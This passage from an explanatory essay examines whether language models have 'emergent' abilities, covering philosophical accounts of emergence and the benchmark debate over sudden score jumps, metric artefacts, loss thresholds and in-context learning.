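The word can also be informative by ruling something out. If we call the organization of an ant colony emergent, we deny that the queen gives orders. If we call a language model's skill at chess emergent, in the sense of "unprogrammed", we deny that anyone wrote a chess program into it. The skill of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, was not emergent in this sense. Its engineers coded it by hand, and people can see what each part of the code is for.

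In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Its companion page *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, which uses Deep Blue as an example, argues that intelligence is understandable in principle. It adds that the warning doesn't depend on this, since a machine no human could ever understand might still kill us. Anyone who rejects talk of emergence as empty therefore still has to deal with such warnings, including those from Yudkowsky, who made that objection famous.

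### Calculators, storms and a 1960s chatbot

A pocket calculator is more than its parts, since no single transistor can multiply. A thunderstorm and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, are also more than their parts. If that were enough to credit a language model with thought, we would have to credit all three with thought too.

Searle raised this objection in 1980 against the "systems reply" to the Chinese room. According to that reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system, which includes him, the rule book and the scratch paper, does. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Searle adds that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for a mind, many mindless things would have one, such as the stomach, which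 one can also describe as processing information.

Luccioni and Rogers make a similar point with a tornado, a standard philosophical example of emergence because it behaves so differently from the dust and debris in it. They accept that language models are emergent in this sense, since nobody can yet explain what the models encode by looking at the parameters. But a small network that sorts reviews into positive and negative is emergent for the same reason.

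Applying Turner's argument to a calculator shows how much this objection weakens it. A calculator is just transistors switching on and off, but a person is just atoms, and a person thinks. So being "just transistors" doesn't show that the calculator lacks interesting abilities. This conclusion is true, because the calculator can multiply. The argument proves too much only if it goes on to conclude that the calculator thinks, and that conclusion would be just as unjustified for a language model.

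Dennett gave a limited reply of this kind in an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books. Dennett had claimed that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying "I digest pizza; my stomach doesn't". Dennett answered that the example depends on the verb, because nobody could find the part of a person that *enjoys* pizza. Denying that a system understands Chinese because none of its parts do is the same kind of mistake as looking for that part. This removes one reason to deny that the Chinese room understands Chinese, but gives no reason to think it does.

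Probability theory makes the limits of the human comparison precise. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a certain model can plan several steps ahead, and let $E$ be the fact that it consists of simple parts and has properties they lack. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

$E$ holds for people, storms, calculators and ELIZA, so it is about equally likely whether or not the model can plan. The last fraction is close to 1, so the odds stay about the same. The fact that the model "just does arithmetic" doesn't change them either, because every computer program just does arithmetic, whatever it can do.

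Sometimes a low-level description justifies a dismissal. "ELIZA just matches keywords" is a good reason not to ask ELIZA for medical advice, because anyone can read its code and see that it contains no information about diseases. Millière and Buckner require this kind of evidence, and "predicts the next token" doesn't provide it. That description applies equally well to the finished model and to a network with random parameters, even though only the finished model can answer a question.

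Millière and Buckner look for positive evidence in experiments on the behavior and inner workings of trained models. One example is SCAN, a test in which a network learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Researchers keep some combinations out of the training data, then check whether the network can carry them out. Early networks did far worse on the new combinations than on familiar ones. Many later transformers had good to perfect scores, some after changes to their design or training data. These results are a reason to credit those transformers with the ability to carry out new combinations of commands, which ELIZA would lack.

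### How surprise turns into a new kind of thing

In *Thoughts on emergence*, a 1990 newsgroup post, the philosopher Chalmers warned that the concept easily slides into something implausible. He later described, in *Varieties of Emergence*, a workshop where about half the papers were on weak emergence and half on strong, so the participants risked talking past each other. The idea of strong emergence dates back to at least 1925, when C. D. Broad wrote that the characteristic properties of certain wholes "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from the most complete knowledge of their parts, in isolation or in other wholes (quoted in *Emergent Properties*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

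With language models, the slide from weak to strong usually starts from surprise:

1. Nobody predicted that the model would have this ability.
2. So nobody could have predicted it.
3. So the ability does not follow from the model's parts and their rules.
4. So the ability is a new kind of thing, with laws of its own.

Havlík makes claims at several of these points. He writes that it is practically impossible to predict when a network will acquire an ability, and that there is no satisfactory way, even in principle, to deduce its power to generalize from a description of each neuron. He also writes that emergent phenomena in general "constitute a new order of existence".

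None of the steps is valid. People may fail to predict something only because they lack the right idea, as physicists did with superconductivity. And even if the result really couldn't be predicted without running the system, step 3 wouldn't follow. Havlík cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ can affect the outcome of training as much as choosing all the starting weights afresh. Nobody could foresee the effect of such a change by inspecting the weights. But training is a series of calculations, and repeating them exactly would produce the same network. Havlík accepts this and compares networks to the weather, which is extremely sensitive to small changes but obeys deterministic laws. He also accepts that a trained network with fixed weights will in theory always give the same output for the same input.

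The claim that a network's abilities can't be deduced from its neurons is true if we describe each neuron alone and leave out the connections. Nobody could work out what a calculator does from a bag of loose transistors either. But once we include the connections, we can calculate the network's response to any text.

A better argument for Havlík is that the calculation yields tokens, and getting from tokens to understanding requires a definition of "understanding French." He points to a similar dispute in physics, where some philosophers deny that anyone has derived thermodynamics from the behavior of molecules alone, because the derivations also rely on ideas from the higher level. A disputed definition might well prevent a complete reduction, but it gives no reason to believe in a new order of existence, since people could disagree about the definition while agreeing on everything the network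 does.

Critics of emergence sometimes rely on a strong meaning too. In *Why there are no emergent properties in Large Language Models* (2024), a post for Communications of the ACM, Mario Aoun imagines a model that passes its sums to a separate program, and calls this "implemented" behavior instead of emergent behavior. Lu and colleagues, whom Havlík quotes, conclude that the abilities of language models are "not truly emergent" because they result from memory, linguistic knowledge and the use of examples in the prompt. If that is a reason not to call an ability emergent, then any ability would stop being emergent once somebody explained it, and "emergent" would mean "unexplained", as Yudkowsky complains. On Butterfield's definition, by contrast, a phase transition remains emergent even if physicists can explain it completely.

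### Emergence as a relation between theories

One way to stop the slide is to define emergence without appealing to surprise. The physicist Sean Carroll, whose account of emergence Turner borrows, and Achyth Parola do this in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024). They want to avoid words like "novel" and "unexpected", which depend on who is judging.

For Carroll and Parola, a theory consists of a set of possible states and a rule for how one state follows another. The micro theory describes a system in detail, with states $a$ and a rule $E_\alpha$. The macro theory describes it in outline, with states $b$ and a rule $E_\beta$. A map $\Phi$ turns each detailed state into an outline state, usually discarding most of the information. The macro theory emerges from the micro theory if

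$$\Phi(E_\alpha(a)) = E_\beta(\Phi(a))$$

For the Earth, this means that an astronomer could follow every atom for a day and then work out the planet's center of mass, or work out the center of mass today and use Newton's laws to predict where it will be tomorrow. Both methods give the same answer. Israeli and Goldenfeld imposed the same condition on cellular automata. Carroll and Parola apply it to theories in general and allow it to hold only approximately or only in certain circumstances, but it is still demanding. An astronomer who recorded only each planet's color would have discarded plenty of information, but could not predict an orbit from what was left.

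Carroll and Parola then classify emergence by how the two theories are related:

| Type | Relation between the theories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The equation holds, and the micro theory need not divide the system into parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Each large object consists of particular neighboring parts, and a short formula gives the map | The Earth's center of mass; fluids |
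| 1b, incompressible | Each large object consists of particular neighboring parts, but the map has to be spelled out case by case | Gliders in the Game of Life |
| 2, nonlocal | The large objects, or their effects on one another, depend on scattered parts | Mental states; treaties |
| 3, augmented | The macro theory has extra variables that the micro state does not determine | Consciousness, on some theories |

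Types 0, 1 and 2 are all weak emergence, and Type 3 is close to strong emergence.

Carroll and Parola replace surprise with the length of the shortest computer program that carries out the map. The program for a fluid is short, since the density is the number of particles in a volume multiplied by their mass. They expect people to be more surprised when the program is long, but its length doesn't depend on anyone's surprise. No general procedure can find the shortest program, although people can estimate its length. The glider is a slightly odd example of an incompressible case, because a complete list of its shapes would be short.

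Carroll and Parola include Type 3 for completeness and doubt that it occurs in physics. A theory of how a system's parts behave already predicts how the whole will behave, so if that prediction fails, something is wrong with the theory. They describe only one way Type 3 could still occur. An extra influence might appear only when a great many parts come together in a special arrangement, such as a brain. Physicists might have missed such an influence because they usually test particles a few at a time.

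### Where a language model belongs

This option isn't available for a language model's behavior. Programmers wrote the rule for artificial neurons rather than inferring it from experiments on a few of them, and the computer applies it in the same way in a network of any size. Nothing the model does can therefore be Type 3. Someone could still claim that a language model has Type 3 experiences, but those experiences wouldn't influence the text, which the arithmetic already determines.

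To choose among the other types, we need two theories. In the micro theory, the state consists of the text so far and all the numbers in the network, and the rule is the arithmetic that produces the next token. If the program picks tokens at random, the state also includes the random numbers. A macro theory might describe the model as translating a French sentence into English. Its state is the meaning of the French sentence and how much of that meaning the English text has expressed so far. Its rule is that the next words will express the next part. If the model is a good translator, the equation holds approximately whenever someone asks for a translation.

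Translation is probably Type 2. Havlík observes that a network's ability to recognize cats is spread across its weights and doesn't belong to any single neuron or layer, and the same is likely true of translation. In Carroll and Parola's scheme, "neighbors" are parts that influence one another strongly, wherever they are. In a transformer, the processing of one token can draw on any earlier token, so it is hard to divide the network into neighborhoods. But if researchers found that a small, self-contained group of components was responsible for some ability, that ability would be Type 1.

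The length of the map also depends on the ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* quotes Anthropic's researchers as reporting that a faithful description of a model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". On their companion page, Yudkowsky and Soares raise the possibility that the machinery behind a single behavior occurs in a thousand different places in the model. So the map for a whole language model can probably hardly be compressed, but the curves that Claude uses to place line breaks have a much shorter description.

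The calculator also satisfies the equation. A short map turns voltages into digits, and the macro theory is ordinary arithmetic, so the calculator is Type 1a. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell would not call its functions emergent, because engineers designed them. Carroll and Parola's definition doesn't exclude designed functions, so anyone who uses it must accept that being emergent is not very impressive.

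### What a claim of emergence has to name

The claim "Translation is an emergent property of this model" doesn't contain enough information to apply the equation, because it specifies neither the variables of the macro theory nor what they predict. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) similarly criticizes the popular use of "emergence" in machine learning because that use implies nothing about a model's internal mechanisms.

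A fuller claim would specify the level, the variables and a prediction. Someone might propose that patterns of activity across a whole layer, rather than single neurons, record a translation's meaning and its target language. They could predict that if researchers change the language pattern from English to German and leave the meaning pattern alone, the model will produce a German sentence with the same meaning. If it produces nonsense or carries on in English, the claim is wrong. Calling the patterns "emergent" wouldn't add anything to this claim.

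*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), a study of transformers trained on an artificial language, also defines the term in a testable way. Its definition requires that the network learn a structure, such as the grammar of the language, and improve nonlinearly on tasks that need this structure. If researchers find only one of the two, the case doesn't fit the definition. The paper models its definition on physical changes such as freezing, where researchers vary the temperature and can tell when a crystal has formed by measuring how the bonds between particles line up.

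Warnings about AI should meet the same standard. The warning "A model trained with ten times as much computation will break into this test network in most of its attempts" specifies the system and what it will do, so a test could prove it wrong. A warning that "dangerous abilities may emerge" is compatible with any outcome.

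## Sudden jumps in benchmark scores, and whether the scoring creates them

The claim that made "emergent" a common word among AI researchers was testable because it specified a test, a family of models and the size at which scores on that test began to rise. The best-known example comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI built in eight sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes asking the models questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?" and checking whether the answer was 1053.

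In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that scores on three-digit addition rose unevenly with model size. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the model with 175 billion got 80 percent. But the loss on ordinary text fell so regularly with size that a simple formula could predict it. They compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. Sums are a tiny part of what a language model predicts, so its arithmetic can change abruptly without much effect on its average loss.

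### The cases Wei and colleagues collected

A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many such cases. It defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, which became the usual definition. Scores stay close to random guessing up to some model size, then rise well above that level. The paper calls this a phase transition and traces its general idea of emergence, that "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", to Anderson's essay. Four years later, the paper had more than 5,500 citations, according to McKenzie.

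The evidence consisted mostly of published results, which Wei and colleagues plotted with one point for each model. The horizontal axis was the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and nobody trains the model further for the task. These are some of the cases:

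| Test | Model family | Size at which the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion |

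The WiC test had already misled GPT-3's developers. Their largest model scored no better than chance when the prompt contained one example, and they suspected that the network's design or its training objective was the cause. PaLM, a Google model with the same general design and about three times as many parameters, then beat chance.

Wei and colleagues also counted techniques as emergent if they helped only large models. One is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. On math word problems, it worked better than asking for the answer directly only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

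The model size at which each of these abilities appears is not fixed. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, another Google model, did no better than chance despite having more than twice as many parameters. Better training data may be one reason. Training on written instructions at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another group later got similar results from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

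Deciding what counts as a jump also took some judgment. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers, by whether scores jumped, rose smoothly or stayed flat. They had no exact cutoff for "near random", so two of them worked together until they agreed on every task they labeled emergent. Arithmetic had a fairly low share of jumps, although some of the earliest examples came from it.

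"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" itself warned that giving a long answer a point only when every part is right "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", an objection that later became famous. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores were still close to chance.

### How a smooth loss can produce a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this objection into a mathematical model. They start by supposing that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows:

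$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Since the loss is $-\ln p$, the probability of getting a single token right is

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

which rises smoothly toward 1. Now suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and earns a point only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, the model's accuracy is about

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

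A researcher could instead count how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. This is the token edit distance. If we ignore additions and deletions, its average is simply the expected number of wrong tokens:

$$\text{wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give very different impressions of the same models:

| Probability of getting each token right | Fully correct answers | Expected wrong tokens |
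|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens per answer falls by two from the first row to the second and by two again from the second to the third, but accuracy rises by three percentage points the first time and 56 the second. Someone who saw only the accuracy would think the model had suddenly learned the task between the second and third rows.

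GPT-3's results on three-digit addition fit this account quite well. If we assume that accuracy was 1 percent at 6 billion parameters and treat each answer as three independent digits, we can estimate the probability of getting each digit right by taking the cube root of the accuracy. Accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 percent at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters give probabilities of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The probability rises by about 0.19 per doubling in size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 0.13 between 13 and 175 billion. So progress per digit was, if anything, slowing down while accuracy seemed to take off. This calculation shows only that steady progress could have produced the jump, not that it did, because it infers the per-digit probabilities from the accuracy instead of measuring them.

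The model also treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A mistake in carrying, for example, can spoil several digits at once. More importantly, the derivation requires the loss on the answers to one particular task to fall smoothly. The regular fall in loss that motivates the first equation is an average over all kinds of text, and a smooth average doesn't guarantee a smooth fall on any one task, as Ganguli and colleagues' comparison with the weather implies. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had to test their explanation on real models.

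### Why a small test can show a score of zero

A score of zero also depends on the number of questions. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, the chance that it gets none of $n$ independent questions right is

$$(1-a)^n$$

A model that gets each token right a quarter of the time will get a five-token answer fully right about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 91 percent chance of scoring zero. If the probability per token rises to 0.4, the model's accuracy on whole answers rises about tenfold, but it still has a 36 percent chance of scoring zero. On a test of 10,000 questions, even the weaker model would get about ten right.

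Some BIG-Bench tasks are much smaller than this. Wei and colleagues note that one of their examples, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so its score can change only in steps of about three percentage points. Scores on such a test can stay flat at zero even as models improve. If the developers also built few large models, the next point on the graph may be much higher.

### Testing the explanation on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and pictures

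Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, performance on the longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. Performance improved more steadily when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. They then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. As expected, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer.

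The second of these findings is the more convincing. A model that gets a small but measurable share of sums right does not lack the ability in the way "emergent" suggests. The smoothness is harder to judge, because there are only four models and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) also object, in their survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that the improvement looks smooth partly because accuracy is measured on a logarithmic scale. That scale is a sensible choice for checking whether accuracy shrinks geometrically, but on some tasks accuracy still rises from under 10 percent to nearly 100.

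The second test covered BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if a jump reflects a change in the models, it should appear under every reasonable metric. But on the list that Wei had labeled by hand, jumps appeared under only 4 of 39 metrics, and more than 92 percent of the jumps appeared under two of them, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Exact string match requires the whole answer to be right. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. With two options, a model can raise the probability of the correct one from 0.10 to 0.49 and still score zero, then get the full point at 0.51.

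The 92 percent is weaker evidence than it sounds. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Multiple-choice grade has a sharp threshold on each question, but the average over hundreds of questions will rise gradually if models cross that threshold at different sizes for different questions. The average will jump only if models cross it on many questions at about the same size, which the metric doesn't explain.

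Schaeffer and colleagues also used an automatic measure of jumps, which divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the median change from one model size to the next. By this measure, at most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible jumps. Berti and colleagues think the cutoff of 100 was too strict. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent look like a jump to most people, but their value is only 8.5. The measure also depends heavily on the choice of models. Adding a few small models that all score about 5 percent would make the median change tiny and the value very large.

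With so many combinations, a few may jump by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations. (The paper says about a million, which seems to be a slip.)

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in image recognition and related tasks, where, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error was below a certain value, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten digits by giving a point only when a network classified every digit in a group correctly.

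These experiments prove that scoring can create an apparent jump when the underlying error falls smoothly, but they can't show that it created any particular jump in a language model.

### What the "mirage" paper does not deny

Schaeffer and colleagues question whether a model's outputs on a task change sharply and unpredictably as its size increases, which is how they define emergent abilities. They stress that they do not claim language models can't have such abilities, only that the cases reported so far may be a mirage. This is easy to miss because of their paper's title and the press's fondness for the word "mirage".

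The largest GPT-3 model got 80 percent of three-digit sums right, and those answers are still right under any other metric, so the argument gives no reason to think GPT-3 can't add. According to the argument, the small models also had more skill than their scores suggest, since they were already getting many of the digits right and occasionally solving a whole problem. Someone who cites the paper to show that language models are "just statistics" would have to explain why the paper found partial ability where others had seen none.

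The paper challenges the use of these graphs as evidence that abilities, including dangerous ones, arrive without warning. It does not support the claim that AI is "just statistics", and Turner's reply to that claim never depended on sudden jumps.

### Wei's replies

Wei answered these criticisms and several others in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei's first reply is that people usually want the exact answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is unclear what partial credit for it would measure.

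Berti and colleagues give an example that makes token edit distance look worse still. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, so it gets almost full credit for an answer that is off by 7,000.

People who give this reply are right about what matters to users, but they accept that the jump may come from the scoring. Both sides could agree that a model's skill with digits grew gradually and that its answers became useful rather suddenly. The formula $p^L$ implies that this will be common in long tasks. If a task has 500 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, a model with a 98 percent chance of getting each step right will finish about one task in 24,000. At 99.9 percent, it will finish about 61 percent. An improvement of less than two percentage points per step would make the model go from looking useless at the task to looking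 good at it. Real models can sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, so the true numbers would differ.

Wei's second reply is that some jumps remain under metrics that give partial credit. In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with every available metric, and the scores still rose sharply at the same model size. One of these metrics was BLEU, which scores a text by counting the words and short phrases it shares with a reference answer.

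The trouble is that partial-credit metrics can be steep too. BLEU combines matches of one, two, three and four words by taking their geometric mean. If a model gets each word right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score is roughly

$$\left(p \cdot p^2 \cdot p^3 \cdot p^4\right)^{1/4} = p^{2.5}$$

Doubling $p$ from 0.3 to 0.6 then raises the score more than fivefold, from about 0.05 to 0.28. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, and found that it also changes sharply when the error per token changes only slightly.

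The loss is better evidence, because it is the quantity that Schaeffer and colleagues assume to be smooth. Wei points to a task in which a model converts phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. The loss on that task has a large kink at about the model size where the score jumps. If the loss bends, the formula $p^L$ can't fully explain the jump. On another task, a modified form of arithmetic, the loss was somewhat smoother than the score. So the scoring seems to account for more of the jump in some tasks than in others.

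Wei also mentions tasks on which scores fall as models grow and then rise sharply. An explanation in which $p$ only rises can't account for the fall, so these cases need a different one.

The third reply is that a smooth measure would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict when models will start getting exact answers right, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. The loss had improved in small models, but Wei and colleagues still could not tell from this at what size the scores would rise. Developers could predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but Wei writes that for some other behaviors, even a model trained with half the computation was not enough to make a prediction.

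This was a fair criticism of the 2023 paper. Schaeffer and colleagues call the improvement "predictable", but they tested predictions about what would happen if they rescored existing models or gave them more questions. They did not use small models to forecast the accuracy of a larger one they had not yet examined. Berti and colleagues point out that Schaeffer and colleagues also described the match between their formula and the data only as qualitative, without error bounds or statistical tests.

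Wei also answers two other objections. One is that the jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number of parameters. Wei redrew one arithmetic graph on an ordinary scale and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The other is that accuracy must be continuous if one looks at enough sizes, since adding one parameter to a million can't turn guessing into 90 percent accuracy. Wei allows that this may be true. But developers multiply the size of their models by two or by eight at a time, and the rise would still be impossible to predict from the flat part of the graph.

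### Thresholds in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots benchmark scores against loss instead of model size. This makes sense because a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a large one trained on less. Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, did better on MMLU than GPT-3, with 175 billion, and used less computation.

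"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" compares models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using 12 tests given at points throughout training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two sets of math word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11 percent, taking the geometric mean over the training text.

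A threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size. If the amount of training text is fixed, the loss falls with the number of parameters roughly as

$$\ell(N) = \ell_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\ell_\infty$ is the part that no increase in size can remove, and $N_0$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. If an ability appears when the loss drops below $\eta$, it appears at a size of

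$$N^{*} = N_0\,(\eta - \ell_\infty)^{-1/\beta}$$

Changing the training text can shift this size, which would help explain why the same ability appeared at different sizes in different families.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the right value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Both metrics had a turning point at about the same loss as accuracy did.

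The Brier score had also been improving before that point, which might seem to support Schaeffer and colleagues. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the answers. Suppose that a model knows nothing and puts all its probability on one of four options at random. It is right a quarter of the time, and its average Brier score is 1.5. If it gives each option a probability of one quarter instead, it still knows nothing, but its score improves to

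$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)^2 + 3\left(\tfrac14\right)^2 = 0.75$$

On both exams, the models had only stopped being confident in their guesses when they reached the threshold, and had not yet done better than 0.75.

This weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, because that score can fall smoothly without smooth progress on the task. The 2022 paper contains a similar warning about the loss. On three multiple-choice tasks, larger models gave higher log-probabilities on average to both the right and wrong options, because their probabilities were less extreme. The two averages moved apart only at the model size where accuracy rose.

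Du and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics cannot eliminate the tipping point, and their evidence supports this for two sets of exam questions. For the math problems, they counted only exact answers, so the flat part of those curves might still come from the metric. They describe the rise below the threshold as gradual, so they found a point where improvement begins rather than a leap to high performance. Either one can surprise someone who has looked only at weaker models.

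The value of 2.2 has no general meaning either, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues add that larger models may not have new tipping points.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In a 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues tested whether these abilities remain when the prompt contains no solved examples. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, the experiments covered 22 tasks and four families of models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA. Without examples, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test of the grammar of sentences with made-up words, which depends on knowing how language is formed. Lu and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed emergent abilities are really in-context learning, the ability to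 pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

If they are right, many of the jumps may have one cause. A model that becomes better at learning from examples will improve at every task that researchers present through examples, so a long list of emergent abilities could overstate how many things have changed.

In-context learning is still an ability that nobody programmed, and using it doesn't make a model's answers any less correct. A low score without examples also doesn't always show that a model can't do the task. The model may have misread the request, as GPT-2 did with the question about a president.

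The models that Lu and colleagues tested are also old now. Berti and colleagues cite later ones, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 96.4 percent of a set of grade-school math problems. High scores don't show how a model gets its answers, so in-context learning could still be involved. But they make it hard to use Lu and colleagues' experiments as evidence of a limit on what language models can do.

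Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Elhady and colleagues in which a sudden jump in scores seems to have depended on in-context learning. Elhady's team took a version of LLaMA trained mainly on English and trained it further on other languages, including Basque. One copy was trained further on only the new language, and another on a mix that included some English. The two became equally good at predicting Basque text. But on multiple-choice tests in Basque, the copy whose further training included English suddenly gained eight percentage points during training, while the other copy's score never rose sharply.

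To find out why, they gave both copies small puzzles without words, such as finding the largest number in a list, with a few solved examples as the only instructions. The copy trained without English had lost nearly all of its ability to learn from examples within the first 2,000 training steps, long before the gap appeared in the other tests. Berti and colleagues say this directly contradicts Du and colleagues, since two models with the same loss had different abilities. But Du and colleagues claimed only that loss predicts performance among models trained on the same text, so the contradiction is milder than that. The result does mean that a loss threshold found in one family of models may not hold in another.

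Another study in the survey, by Wang and colleagues, bears more directly on the "just statistics" claim. They measured how closely the probabilities of Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, follow the frequency of related phrases in the training text. On trivia questions, the connection was fairly strong and grew with model size. On translation and math word problems, it weakened as the models grew. Larger models relied more on remembered text for facts, and less for tasks whose answers were unlikely to be in the text.

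### The dispute since then

Later evidence conflicts with both the view that sudden jumps are typical of large models and the view that scoring explains them all. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang examined two sets of results from a public ranking of language models, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models. They found no sharp transition on any of the 12 benchmarks. Scores changed continuously with model size, though not always upward, and on the harder tests the gains became unpredictable above about 84 billion parameters.

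These are many more models than anyone in the earlier dispute had examined. But they differ in design, training text and later training, and pooling them could hide real jumps. If every family improved suddenly but at a different model size, the average would rise gradually. Averaging can also hide jumps within one family, because models that differ only in their random seed sometimes end up on opposite sides of a jump.

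The survey also describes a partial answer to Wei's point about prediction. Wu and Lo sorted the MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The overall score stayed flat while the two trends canceled out, then rose sharply when both were rising. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the hard and easy questions and predicted the rise better than the usual method, which fits a single S-shaped curve to the overall score. So the smaller models' results did contain some warning of the rise, but averaging all the questions together hid it. But the method needs existing results to sort the questions by difficulty, and Berti and colleagues caution that it may not work for new tasks or for answers that a model has to write out.

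## What controlled training experiments show about abrupt learning

Each point on the graphs that Wei and Schaeffer argued about usually represents a single training run. Every run depends partly on chance, because a random seed determines the network's starting parameters and often the order of the training text. Suppose a model with 13 billion parameters fails a test and one with 175 billion passes it. The difference in size may be the reason, or perhaps networks of both sizes learn the skill on some runs and not others, and the smaller one happened not to learn it. We can't determine which explanation is right by rescoring the same two models with a different metric. Using the same seed at every size is standard practice, but it doesn't help either, because a small network's starting parameters have no meaningful relation to a large one's, even when both come from the same seed.

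Finding out requires training the same network many times and changing only the seed. This would cost far too much with a model as large as GPT-3, so *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses small models.

### Two hundred attempts at learning addition

In their main experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to add long numbers. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40, so a network could pass only by adding longer numbers than any it had seen. To make this feasible, they had the networks write each answer backwards, starting with the last digit as people do on paper, and added hints that marked each digit's position. They varied the number of layers or the width of each layer, and trained 200 copies at each size.

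At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one with high accuracy on the longer numbers and one with low accuracy. If a copy has a probability $q$ of landing in the successful group, the average accuracy of all the copies is

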